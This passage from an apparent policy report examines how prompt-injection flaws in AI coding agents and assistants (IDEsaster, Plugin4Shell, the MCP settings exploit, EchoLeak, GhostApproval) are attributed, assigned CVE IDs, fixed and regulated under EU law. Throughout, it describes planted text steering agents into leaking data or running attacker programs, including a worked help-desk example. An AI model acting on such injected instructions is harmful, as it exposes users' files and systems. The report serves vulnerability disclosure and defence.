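Ravia argues that prompt injection gives outsiders access to code that suppliers had not considered exposed. Someone on the internet can't normally choose the folder a program works in on another person's computer, but an agent may let the model choose it, and injected text can influence that choice. Cursor first decided that the problem was how the attacker's text arrived, then decided that it was the faulty file controls. The second decision was more useful because Cursor could repair the controls however the text arrived.

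### IDEsaster and the old features of code editors

The security researcher Ari Marzouk published a larger set of reports, called IDEsaster, in December 2025. In these exploits, planted text influenced the model, the agent carried out the model's request, and a long-standing feature of the code editor turned that action into a data leak or a way to run programs. No single component had to do anything that looked very dangerous.

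Editors had offered these features for years, and suppliers had reason to consider them safe while a person controlled the editor. Marzouk argued that the companies adding agents had left the underlying editor out of their threat models. The combination was new, and it made the product less safe without requiring a change to the editor or the model.

The reports led to 24 CVE IDs for separate products. This fits the CVE rule on shared functionality, provided each supplier could have used the editor's features securely, for instance by asking for approval before the agent changed the relevant settings. Anthropic instead addressed the finding for Claude Code with a warning in its documentation. Such a warning may count in a supplier's favour under the CVE rules, but it protects only users who read and follow it.

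Even with separate IDs, suppliers and CNAs can disagree about whether the underlying flaw is in the agent, the editor or the way the two were connected.

### Plugin4Shell needed no model error

The uncertain status of language models does not explain all of this disagreement. Plugin4Shell, which researchers at Air Security published on 17 September 2026, is a useful comparison because the model played no part in the mistake. Four coding agents installed add-ons without checking that the code they received was the reviewed version.

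Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that the fix takes one line of code. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for GitHub Copilot by 21 September, and Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

So only two of the four products had a fix, even though nobody had to decide whether a model was defective. Google's reason was about the product's future rather than its security.

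Manifold Security's findings earlier that month had a similar outcome. According to 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드·코덱스·커서 등 AI 에이전트 8건 결함, .git 설정으로 명령 몰래 실행*, the company reported eight flaws in seven coding agents that let commands in a project's own settings run, and four remained unresolved. Some of the delay in fixing combined exploits is probably the ordinary delay in fixing software.

### Is the flaw in the protocol or the products?

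Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as an open standard in November 2024. An assistant can use MCP to start a program on the user's computer by running a command from a settings file, so whoever controls that file can choose what runs.

In April 2026, the security company OX Security disclosed that a prompt injection could change this file in Windsurf and run an attacker's program without the user's approval (CVE-2026-30615). At least 11 other CVE IDs cover similar flaws. Critics traced the root cause to the official MCP software development kit, which many products rely on. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft declined to issue IDs for their own tools, saying that changing the file required the user's explicit permission.

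Starting programs is part of what MCP is for, so that ability alone doesn't make the protocol defective. A product can use MCP more safely by preventing the model from changing the settings file, or by showing the user the exact command and asking for approval. Because safer use is possible, the CVE rule on shared functionality favours separate IDs for the products that lacked such safeguards. The permission argument doesn't apply to Windsurf, because its user never had to give permission.

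The critics still have a reasonable point about the development kit. If a dozen suppliers make the same mistake, a safer default in the kit might protect users faster than a dozen separate repairs. Even if suppliers can use the kit securely, it may still be badly designed for them.

### What predicted acceptance?

These cases come from a small group of companies, and researchers chose which ones to publish, so they are better evidence of the reasons companies gave than of how often companies accept such reports.

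Companies that explicitly refused a report most often cited their threat model, but it was hard to predict from the threat model how a company would respond. Cursor abandoned its first interpretation within three days. Researchers also disagreed about what Anthropic's rules excluded. The person who reported the VS Code flaw could find no relevant exclusion in Anthropic's public guidelines, while Adversa AI said that reviewers had cited one about file links, which Adversa believed was meant for shortcuts that developers create themselves.

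Whether the user had approved anything was a more practical guide to how companies responded. In most of the refusals, the user had trusted a folder, approved an action or supposedly had to give permission. Cursor's first refusal of Cato's reports involved no such step, and the company soon reversed it. Augment is the main exception, because it declined to fix a flaw that required no approval. A researcher who can demonstrate the same harm without an approval step will therefore probably have a stronger case, even if the coding mistake is identical.

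Companies were more likely to act when the repair was small and local, whether or not they admitted to a vulnerability. Anthropic could show a file's real location without changing its model or conceding that Wiz was right. Ending permanent trust in folders would be more disruptive because users would have to answer the same question repeatedly, and none of the three companies that received that report made a change. But Microsoft's delay over Plugin4Shell shows that a small repair did not guarantee prompt action.

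The approaching publication of Wiz's GhostApproval may have encouraged Anthropic and Cognition to reply, but it did not lead to a repair for Windsurf. Anthropic explained its earlier warning the day before publication. Cognition took more than three months to acknowledge Wiz's report, and did so 15 days before publication. Amazon, Cursor and Google all repaired their products before GhostApproval came out.

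*Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, November 2026) reported that the security company Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in products built around MCP. Suppliers had fixed the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, but many of those it had reported privately remained unfixed. This could mean that publicity gets flaws fixed, or equally that Alt Security waited for the fixes before publishing, as security researchers often do.

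## How does the assignment of fault decide who fixes what?

Once someone names a component as vulnerable, customers look to its supplier for a fix and use its version number to tell whether they are exposed. Naming the help desk's file tool would therefore lead to very different work than naming the help desk's model, even though both contributed to the same leak.

### From the record to the repair

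If a CNA names the file tool, the fix follows a familiar routine. The tool's author adds the path check and releases it as, say, version 1.4, and the CVE record lists earlier versions as affected. Many companies run vulnerability scanners, which identify the software on their machines and look up each version in a list of known flaws. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) gives the example of a web server running Apache 2.2.31. A scanner that recognises the version can match it to CVE-2017-9788 and recommend an upgrade. Other companies that use the file tool could learn about the missing check in the same way, even if they have never heard of the help desk.

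The duty to patch a flaw can depend on whether it has a CVE ID. US security regulations require federal civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the government's catalogue. The NVD requires a CVE ID for every entry, so on that reading an agency has no duty to patch a flaw without one, even if the press has covered it widely.

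If the CNA names the model, the developer may have to retrain it, change its architecture or redefine its purpose (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*). The developer could also filter the model's inputs and outputs. Any of these might make the attack less likely, but the developer couldn't be certain that any version was free of the flaw. Most customers rent their models over the internet and can't see which version they are using, so a scanner on their own machines has no model to inspect.

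A vulnerability blamed on a model can still be fixed in the surrounding software. According to Cattell and colleagues, the first CVE ID for a problem caused by a machine-learning model was CVE-2019-20634, which concerned a system from the security company Proofpoint. Outsiders could use the scores the system gave to messages to build a copy of its model. The mitigation was to limit the information the system gave out.

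Blaming the deployer usually leads to a change in the documentation. The tool's author might add a warning that the tool's account should be able to read only one folder, but every deployer would then have to find the warning and act on it. A scanner that works from CVE IDs won't flag overly broad permissions like the help desk's. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* cites misconfigured file permissions as a common example of a vulnerability that never gets an ID.

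If nobody is named as at fault, there is no record of the vulnerability to search for. A supplier may still improve its product, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's file warnings after rejecting the GhostApproval report, but customers with an older version have no standard way to find out which improvements they lack.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose the help desk's model follows planted instructions in 2% of attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The figure is invented, though it is within the range that the Gray Swan competition found for leading models. An outsider who submits 100 tickets will fail every time with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. The probability that at least one ticket works is

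1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

Suppose the assistant has a second tool, which sends email without checking who the recipient is. For each tool, the table gives the chance that at least one of 100 tickets aimed at it will succeed.

| Repair | Leak through the file tool | Leak through the email tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Path check in the file tool | 0% | 87% |
| Model that follows planted instructions in 0.2% of attempts | 18% | 18% |
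| Both | 0% | 18% |

The path check closes the first route completely. It would work as well against a million tickets as against 100, because it doesn't depend on how the model responds. But it does nothing about the email tool or any other tool that lacks a check.

Making the model ten times more resistant helps with both tools and with every other product that uses the model, including products with missing checks that nobody has found yet. However, it leaves both routes open to attack, and an attacker can cancel out the improvement by submitting 1,000 tickets instead of 100. Keeping the risk from 100 tickets below 1% would require the model to follow planted instructions only about once in 10,000 attempts, which is 1/200 of its original rate.

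Real attempts are not independent. If a particular wording always works or always fails, submitting it again is pointless, and the outsider needs 100 different wordings. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. An attacker needs 50 tickets on average at a success rate of 2%, and 500 at 0.2%. The help desk is much more likely to notice and block someone who sends 500 strange tickets than someone who sends 50, so a more resistant model can be worth more than the table shows.

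### Which repair should come first?

If someone can write down exactly what the tool must never do, it is usually better to fix the tool first. A check in the tool is especially urgent when a single successful attack would do serious damage, because even a 0.2% failure rate is too high.

Fixing the model should come first if no such rule exists, as with the AI analyst that reads security logs. It also makes sense when thousands of tools depend on the model and many of their authors have stopped maintaining them. If a recent update made a hosted model easier to manipulate, its developer may be able to restore the previous version for all customers at once, probably sooner than most of them would install a patch.

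The two repairs cover different failures, so doing both is not duplication. A path check can't protect customers' records inside the permitted folder, and a better model can't stop a visitor who reaches the tool through a website. Each also provides some protection if the other is faulty.

One supplier may wrongly treat the other's repair as a substitute for its own. If the tool's author leaves out the path check because the latest models rarely follow planted text, the protection disappears when a deployer switches to a cheaper model, and the author may never find out.

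### EchoLeak

The choice between repairs is easier when one company controls the whole product. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in its workplace AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The flaw, which the researchers called EchoLeak, let an attacker make Copilot send out confidential information without the user doing anything. Windows Central reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and that there was no evidence of real attacks. In June, Microsoft published an advisory that rated the flaw critical and, as SecurityWeek reported, told customers they didn't need to do anything.

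GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reproduces the record for CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft assigned the ID itself and named Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product. The record doesn't mention a language model. It has only a hyphen in place of the usual version number and carries the CVE Program's tag for hosted services. Customers had nothing to install because the vulnerable software had never been on their machines.

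Naming the whole assistant worked well here because Microsoft could change the model, the surrounding software or both without first persuading another supplier that it was at fault. But the record doesn't show which Microsoft changed. It has a one-sentence description about "AI command injection" and a single weakness label, CWE-74, which is a broad entry for injection flaws. A company with a similar assistant could learn from the record that such products can leak data, but not how to prevent it.

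The record also gives two severity scores, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the NVD's analysts. They differ because Microsoft judged that the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component and included a slight loss of integrity, and the analysts accepted neither point. So people can disagree about where a vulnerable system ends even when one supplier owns all of it.

### CVE IDs that require no customer action

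A CVE ID normally helps customers find and install a repair, but they have reasons to want one even after the supplier has repaired its own servers. If confidential data could have leaked before May 2025, a company that used Copilot might want to examine its logs or warn its own clients. A prospective customer might want to know what has gone wrong with the product.

The public record also preserves evidence of flaws in hosted models. Cattell and colleagues point out that after a supplier repairs a hosted model, nobody outside the supplier can reproduce the problem. Without the record, researchers who later study such flaws may have only the supplier's recollection or a news story.

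Tools designed for installed software can give misleading results for these records. The EchoLeak entry in GCVE includes a forecast from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. In November 2026, EchoLeak's score was about 7%, higher than for 94% of vulnerabilities, although Microsoft had fixed the flaw 18 months earlier. An analyst who sorted a list by this forecast would find EchoLeak near the top but would have no patch to apply.

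A company could use the tag for hosted services to get around this, by having its software send tagged records to the people who investigate possible breaches instead of those who install updates. That would work better if suppliers also stated when the flaw first appeared and when they repaired it, which the EchoLeak record omits. Investigators need both dates to know which logs to check.

CVE IDs for hosted services were rare when Cattell and colleagues wrote in 2024, and suppliers still differ over them. OpenAI generally doesn't assign IDs for flaws on its own servers. CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* describes recent advice from American, Japanese and Dutch agencies on handling reports and assigning CVE IDs. The advice is aimed at online service providers as well as software manufacturers, which makes it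 harder for a hosted supplier to argue that the system doesn't apply to it.

### CERT/CC's experience with AI reports

No single company is in Microsoft's position with the help desk, because its model, framework and tool come from different suppliers. When a flaw in ordinary software affects several companies, a coordinator often steps in. One of the best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts the suppliers, arranges when to disclose the flaw and publishes a vulnerability note.

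In 2023, the university also set up an AI Security Incident Response Team. At a 2024 conference, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, who help run the team, described its first six months. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, they found that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and occur throughout the system, and that the complexity of AI systems makes problems harder to sort and diagnose. The team accepts ordinary software flaws, weaknesses in machine learning, and flaws that lead to joint attacks on both. It could therefore accept the help-desk leak without first deciding which component was to blame.

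When CERT/CC publishes a note, however, it has to name someone. Its list of notes for February 2025 includes one on PandasAI, in which a prompt injection could let an attacker run code, and the note's title names the software. CERT/CC's *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* (2025) names Retell AI, whose service creates voice agents with too many permissions. Retell AI uses OpenAI's models, but Retell AI is the company that can remove the permissions.

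CERT/CC achieved less when it coordinated a report about the behaviour of models. Its note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight AI services that were susceptible to at least one of two jailbreaks. The note's table covers seven suppliers, most of which CERT/CC had notified about seven weeks before publication. The table has no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI or X. DeepSeek's statement called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability". The table marks DeepSeek as not affected by the first jailbreak, but the note's description lists it as affected by both. Microsoft isn't in the table, although its Copilot is among the eight services.

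According to the note's one-sentence "Solution" section, various suppliers have provided statements and changed their services. The section doesn't identify the suppliers or give any dates, so a customer of one of the eight services can't tell from it whether its supplier has done anything.

Jailbreaks that produce forbidden content are an unfair test of how these companies would treat a data leak, and CERT/CC considered the two jailbreaks low in severity on their own. The vagueness comes more from the format of the notes. The machine-readable version of another note by Christopher Cullen, who wrote the one about jailbreaks, includes a disclaimer that such notes mainly identify affected suppliers and not specific products. For installed software, a reader can use the supplier's name to find an advisory that gives a version number, but a hosted model may have no such advisory.

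A further disadvantage of a note without a CVE ID is that CVE-based scanners miss the flaw. In 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber found a way past the machine-learning model in Cylance's malware detector. CERT/CC published a note, but according to Cattell and colleagues the flaw never received a CVE ID. A company that relied on a CVE-based scanner would not have learned about it unless someone there read CERT/CC's notes.

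### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Cattell and colleagues proposed a separate process for models, called coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". The developer would set out that intent and scope in an extended model card, a document describing what the model is for and what it can't do. Automated tools would help verify reports, and an independent panel would settle disputes between reporters and developers.

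The process allows for the mistakes that machine-learning models are expected to make. A developer learns very little from one spam message that gets through a filter, and even thousands may only mean that the training data needs a small update. A report is valuable when it describes an easy, repeatable way around the filter. Somebody reporting the help desk's model would likewise need more evidence than one successful ticket, such as a success rate over many attempts.

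An extended model card could settle part of the argument about fault in advance by stating whether the developer intended the model for agents that read strangers' documents. A developer might be tempted to write a very narrow card. Cattell and colleagues partly anticipate this, since their process could expand the scope to include common uses the developer had not foreseen.

The panel would judge models, though, and if it ruled that the model was flawed, the tool's author still wouldn't know whether to add a path check. Cattell and colleagues had also only designed the panel and outlined a pilot, so they had no results showing that suppliers would accept its decisions.

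In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) argue that applying ordinary cybersecurity reporting to AI is "doomed to fail". One of the unsolved problems they list is how to ensure that the right organisation takes ownership of a vulnerability. They want an independent third party to oversee reporting and advise those affected, and they expect AI agents to make the problems worse.

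Secrecy, another concern of Bieringer and colleagues, matters a great deal for combined exploits. Developers keep their models and data confidential, so outsiders often can't reproduce or verify a flaw. To see the whole help-desk attack, the tool's author would need access to the model and the company's private prompt. But the author could confirm the missing path check without either, by asking the tool for a forbidden file. That half of the exploit fits existing procedures. McIlvenny and Touhill, who had handled AI reports, concluded that cybersecurity processes are mature and should evolve to support AI. Their view seems right for flaws in the surrounding software, but Bieringer and colleagues have a stronger case about the model.

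### FLARE-AI

A less ambitious approach is to send each report to everyone who might need it and decide who is at fault later. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source reporting system built on this principle.

The team began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, government agencies, incident databases and others. It also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Longpre and colleagues grouped the problems they found under five headings:

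- researchers don't know which reporting channels exist or how they work
- the channels accept different things and classify them differently
- the forms ask for inconsistent information and omit details that recipients need
- recipients rarely pass reports on to other affected organisations
- there is little guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as images of child sexual abuse

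The forms ranged from seven fields for OpenAI's bug bounty to 53 for MITRE ATLAS. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.

The missing details are particularly important for assigning fault. Developers told the team that they need to know the model's version and how the reporter reached it, for example through a website or inside another company's product like Cursor. Most systems collect only the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. A developer may be unable to tell from the name alone whether a failure came from its model or from something the other company built around it.

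A FLARE-AI report starts with three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could someone with bad intentions use it, and does it involve child sexual abuse material? If it does involve such material, the system refers the reporter to the appropriate authorities. The later questions depend on these answers. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The system then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, which the reporter can download or send to several recipients at once. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default.

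With this design, a researcher who discovers the help-desk leak can report it without first deciding who was at fault. If the report names a model, FLARE-AI adds the relevant developer, coordinators and databases to the list of recipients. But sending five organisations the same report doesn't give any of them the job of fixing it, and each might reasonably assume that another is doing so.

CERT/CC could fill that gap. FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating disclosure. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts will review reports sent through VINCE and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected suppliers. They can also issue CVE IDs and vulnerability notes. McIlvenny, who advised the project, said that someone who finds a flaw in one model usually isn't checking whether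 other suppliers share it.

The help desk would still be a difficult case. FLARE-AI's recipients are mostly AI developers, agencies, databases and coordinators, so the volunteer who wrote the file tool is unlikely to be among them, and CERT/CC would have to find him. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work flaws that spread through the AI supply chain, including through dependence on another company's model.

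There is little evidence so far about how well FLARE-AI works. Security researchers tested early prototypes by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team used their comments to correct problems such as ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options. These sessions show that people could use the form, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. Wider distribution also adds risk, because details of an unrepaired flaw could leak from any additional recipient.

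### Why suppliers point elsewhere

Even with better reporting, the tool's author and the model's developer still have an incentive to blame each other. The author avoids a CVE record and the work of releasing a patch if a CVE Numbering Authority is convinced that the model was at fault, while the developer avoids retraining that might not succeed if the authority blames the tool. Both can argue honestly in the case of a combined exploit, because each component contributed to it.

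Even well-connected reporters struggle to get developers to fix flaws in their models. AI Frontiers describes the experience of Adam Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for many leading developers before release. The developers listen to its findings, but they dispute how severe the flaws are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. This is one organisation's account and mainly concerns jailbreaks, but an unknown researcher is unlikely to be treated better.

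Blaming language models in general suits nearly everyone. An application company can say that prompt injection is an unsolved problem for the whole industry, and a model developer can say that its competitors' models have the same weakness. Both statements are true, but neither gets the vulnerability fixed. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* describes a similar problem with flaws in machine-learning algorithms, which don't fit the usual assumptions about who is responsible for fixing a vulnerability with a CVE ID. An algorithm may have thousands of users and no supplier. But the paper considers a trained model fairly clearly a product, so someone can be asked to improve it.

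A reporter can make blame useful by being specific. Reporting that a model version obeys planted text in 2% of attempts, up from 0.5% in the previous version, gives the developer something to investigate and customers a reason to ask for the older version. Reporting only that language models obey planted text doesn't give anyone a task.

At the help desk, the CVE record could list the file tool, and its description could include the fact that a model reading outsiders' tickets can trigger the flaw. The reporter could separately send the model's developer a measured success rate. Each supplier would then have something to fix and would not have to wait for the other to admit fault.

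## Who is answerable in law when two suppliers' products fail together?

Suppliers mostly coordinate repairs voluntarily, but the law can oblige them to act. It can also place duties on several suppliers over one flaw, whereas a CVE record usually lists one product. Three European Union laws matter most. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security duties for companies that sell software and connected devices. The Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) sets out who must compensate people harmed by defective products. The AI Act (2024) adds duties for certain AI systems and models.

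Two of the three changed in 2026. In May, the EU corrected the sentence that defines which products the Directive covers. In July, the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

| Law | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting attacks and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
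| Cyber Resilience Act | Most other duties, including those about components | 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation | Products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 |
| AI Act | General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act | High-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules |

### The Cyber Resilience Act starts with whoever sells the whole product

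The company that built the help desk's assistant for its own staff falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act because it didn't supply the assistant to anyone else. If a software company instead sold the same assistant to many businesses as a program they install, that company would be the manufacturer. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's final guidance of July 2026 confirms that anyone who assembles components into a new product and sells it under their own name is the manufacturer of the whole product, even if they bought every part. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows how the Commission interprets the Act.

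The manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities in the entire product, including its components, for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. This duty applies even if nobody has decided whether the model or the file tool was more at fault.

The Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. Unlike the CVE definition, it does not mention a security policy. A model's tendency to follow planted text is a susceptibility in the ordinary sense, so the assistant could have a vulnerability under the Act even if all its tools worked as documented.

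Manufacturers must also exercise due diligence over third-party components, so that these don't compromise the product. The Act's suggested methods include checking a component's history of security updates, looking for it in public vulnerability databases, and running extra tests. A database search might well reveal the file tool's missing path check, but it would reveal very little about the model, because CVE records rarely name models. A careful manufacturer would therefore have to test the model itself.

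A manufacturer can't avoid dealing with the remaining risk by declaring that it accepts it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that if the available measures can't adequately address a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. This resembles David C's advice that some systems may not be a good use of a language model, but here a regulator could enforce the requirement. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), from the security consultancy Schutzwerk, adds that a vague disclaimer doesn't make the customer responsible for an unresolved design problem. A seller that wrote "process only trusted tickets" in the manual of a help-desk product would be in a weak position.

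### When must a manufacturer tell the component's maker?

A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, and must deal with it in its own product. It must also share any fix it has written. The seller of the assistant would therefore have to tell the volunteer about the missing path check and offer him the corrected code, which he would be free to reject.

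Under a March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), manufacturers would have to report only vulnerabilities that exist in the component itself. They would not have to report those that result from combining the component with other code, although the Commission encouraged them to share what they had learned.

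Under that reading, as under the CVE rules, the answer depends on what the tool's author promised. If he promised to confine the tool to one folder, the seller must report the missing check. Otherwise the seller could treat the flaw as a result of the integration, fix its own product and tell nobody. Other companies that had made the same mistake with the same tool would then not learn about the flaw from the seller.

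The susceptibility to prompt injection is in the model itself, whatever tools surround it. But Addleshaw Goddard reports that manufacturers need not notify a maintainer of a vulnerability if they can confirm that the maintainer already knows about it. Every large model developer knows about prompt injection, so a seller could argue that it has nothing to report. That argument is much weaker for a specific finding, such as that an update made the model four times as easy to manipulate.

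### Is a model reached over a network part of the product?

The Act treats remote data processing as part of the product only if the product could not perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer either designed and developed the software or had somebody do so under its responsibility.

A rented model meets the first condition, since the assistant can't read a ticket without it, but normally fails the second. In the draft guidance, the European Commission interpreted "under its responsibility" to mean software that is built solely for the manufacturer, to its specifications, and that the manufacturer owns rather than licenses. Licensing a slightly modified version of an existing service would not be enough, so a seller that lightly customised a rented model would probably still be using somebody else's product.

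The Commission's closest example is a banking app with a customer-support chat that another company developed and runs. The bank should treat the chat like a third-party component, even though it does not count as remote data processing. The bank has to assess the risks, exercise due diligence and put protections in its own app, such as keeping the chat away from core banking functions. According to Schutzwerk, which gives the example of rented storage, the final guidance keeps this approach for generic third-party services.

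The answer for a language model thus depends on who built it and where it runs.

| Arrangement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The seller rents a general model from another company | Like a component |
| The seller trained the model and runs it on its own or rented servers | Remote data processing, so part of the product |
| The seller ships another company's model inside the program | Component |
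| The seller's own code on a server builds the prompts and runs the agent's loop | Remote data processing, so part of the product |

A single request from the assistant can cross this boundary twice. The seller's server assembles the prompt, the developer's server runs the model, and the seller's server reads the reply. The seller has to make its own code meet the Act's requirements, but it can only investigate the model and guard against its failures.

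Hosted models also change without notice. Under the draft, a major change to a third party's cloud service doesn't count as a substantial modification of the product, so it would not trigger a new conformity assessment. But manufacturers should try to ensure that providers tell them about changes, and may then have to revise their risk assessment, strengthen their own controls or find another provider. The Commission suggests putting security guarantees in the service contract, though a large developer may have little reason to give them to a small customer.

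The developer may have no manufacturer's duties for a model it only rents out. Under the final guidance, the Act excludes software that runs remotely and that users only access, unless it supports the functions of a covered product. A help-desk assistant that customers used only through a web browser would therefore normally be outside the Act, even with identical flaws. Cloud services fall under NIS 2, a separate EU directive on network security.

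### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

The duty to report attacks took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They report through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

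Suppose the seller becomes reasonably certain at 9 a.m. on a Monday that somebody has used planted tickets to steal files through its assistant. It must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It must send a final report on the vulnerability within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available. The seller must also inform affected users.

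The duty applies to products already on the market and, unlike the duty to repair, continues after the support period ends. But a newly published CVE record for a component does not by itself trigger the duty. According to Schutzwerk, the manufacturer has to establish whether its product contains the vulnerable code, whether an attacker can reach that code in the product, and whether somebody is exploiting it there. Two sellers that use the same file tool could therefore have different duties in the same week if attackers have targeted only one of them.

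The seller must report an attack on its product, so it can send the first warning before it and its suppliers agree on the cause. GhostApproval and most of the other cases that researchers demonstrated on their own machines would not have triggered this duty, because no malicious actor was involved.

ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that open-source stewards must report too, to the extent that they help develop the product. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that supports open-source software intended for commercial use but is not its manufacturer. The group behind the agent framework might be one. Stewards face no fines under the Act. The Act does not apply to the volunteer who wrote the file tool if he gives the tool away and makes no money from it.

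### The Product Liability Directive lets the injured person choose

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Directive into national law. It makes manufacturers liable without proof that they were careless. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, although courts can presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

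The Directive explicitly counts software as a product. As DataGuidance's *EU* notes, recital 13 of the Directive says the law should treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The definition of a manufacturer also includes a company that develops a product for its own use. The company that built its own help-desk assistant could therefore be liable under the Directive, even though the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover that company.

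A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A tool sold for use with language models might therefore be defective if it carries out every request without checking it, because its maker should foresee that a model could be manipulated. The same tool would be safe in a program where only the owner could choose the file.

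Under the Directive, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product if the component made the product defective and the product's maker integrated it or agreed to its integration. Components include any digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A rented language model fits that description no matter who designed it, so the Directive avoids most of the difficulty over remote data processing.

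Component makers have a defence if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to the instructions its manufacturer gave them. A model developer would surely rely on this defence, arguing that the assistant's designer connected the model to a tool that didn't check file paths. The argument is strong in the case of the leaked file, but it would be weaker if the developer had advertised the model as safe for reading strangers' documents.

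Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time. It would not help much with prompt injection, which is already widely known, and a developer can't use it merely because nobody knows a complete cure. Member states may also restrict this defence.

If several suppliers are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them. Suppose a planted ticket makes the assistant delete a customer's family photographs, and restoring them costs €3,000. If the assistant's seller and the model's developer are both liable, the customer can claim the whole €3,000 from the seller without having to work out which company contributed more. The seller can then try to recover a share from the developer under national law. The seller can't reduce the customer's claim on the grounds that a criminal wrote the ticket,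 and no contract between the suppliers can limit what the customer receives.

The seller may still have to pay all the compensation. It can't recover from a software supplier if it waived that right by contract and the supplier was a small enterprise when it put the component on the market. The Directive protects volunteers by exempting open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a seller that builds such a component into its product is still liable for the damage the component's defects cause.

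The Directive offers little help with the original help-desk leak, however. It covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover the disclosure of a confidential file, and companies can't claim for their own losses. Customers whose personal data leaked would have to rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation, which the Directive leaves unchanged. That law also allows a person to recover the full amount from any one of several companies responsible for the same damage.

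### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate and robust, and to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their outputs or behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. The provider of the whole system is responsible for meeting these requirements. A help desk that answers routine tickets is unlikely to count as high-risk, but the rule would clearly cover David C's example of an applicant who hides instructions in a CV.

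A high-risk product may also be subject to the Cyber Resilience Act. If it meets that law's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity shows the required level of protection, it is deemed to satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. It must still meet the article's accuracy and robustness requirements separately. It isn't obvious whether prompt injection falls under robustness or cybersecurity, since the attacker exploits the model's lack of robustness to breach security. Orrick reports that the Commission may issue guidance on how the two laws interact.

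Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, so the provider might have a contract with the model's developer but none with the author of the file tool. Separately, the developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations, whether or not their products are high-risk. Many open models are exempt from this requirement.

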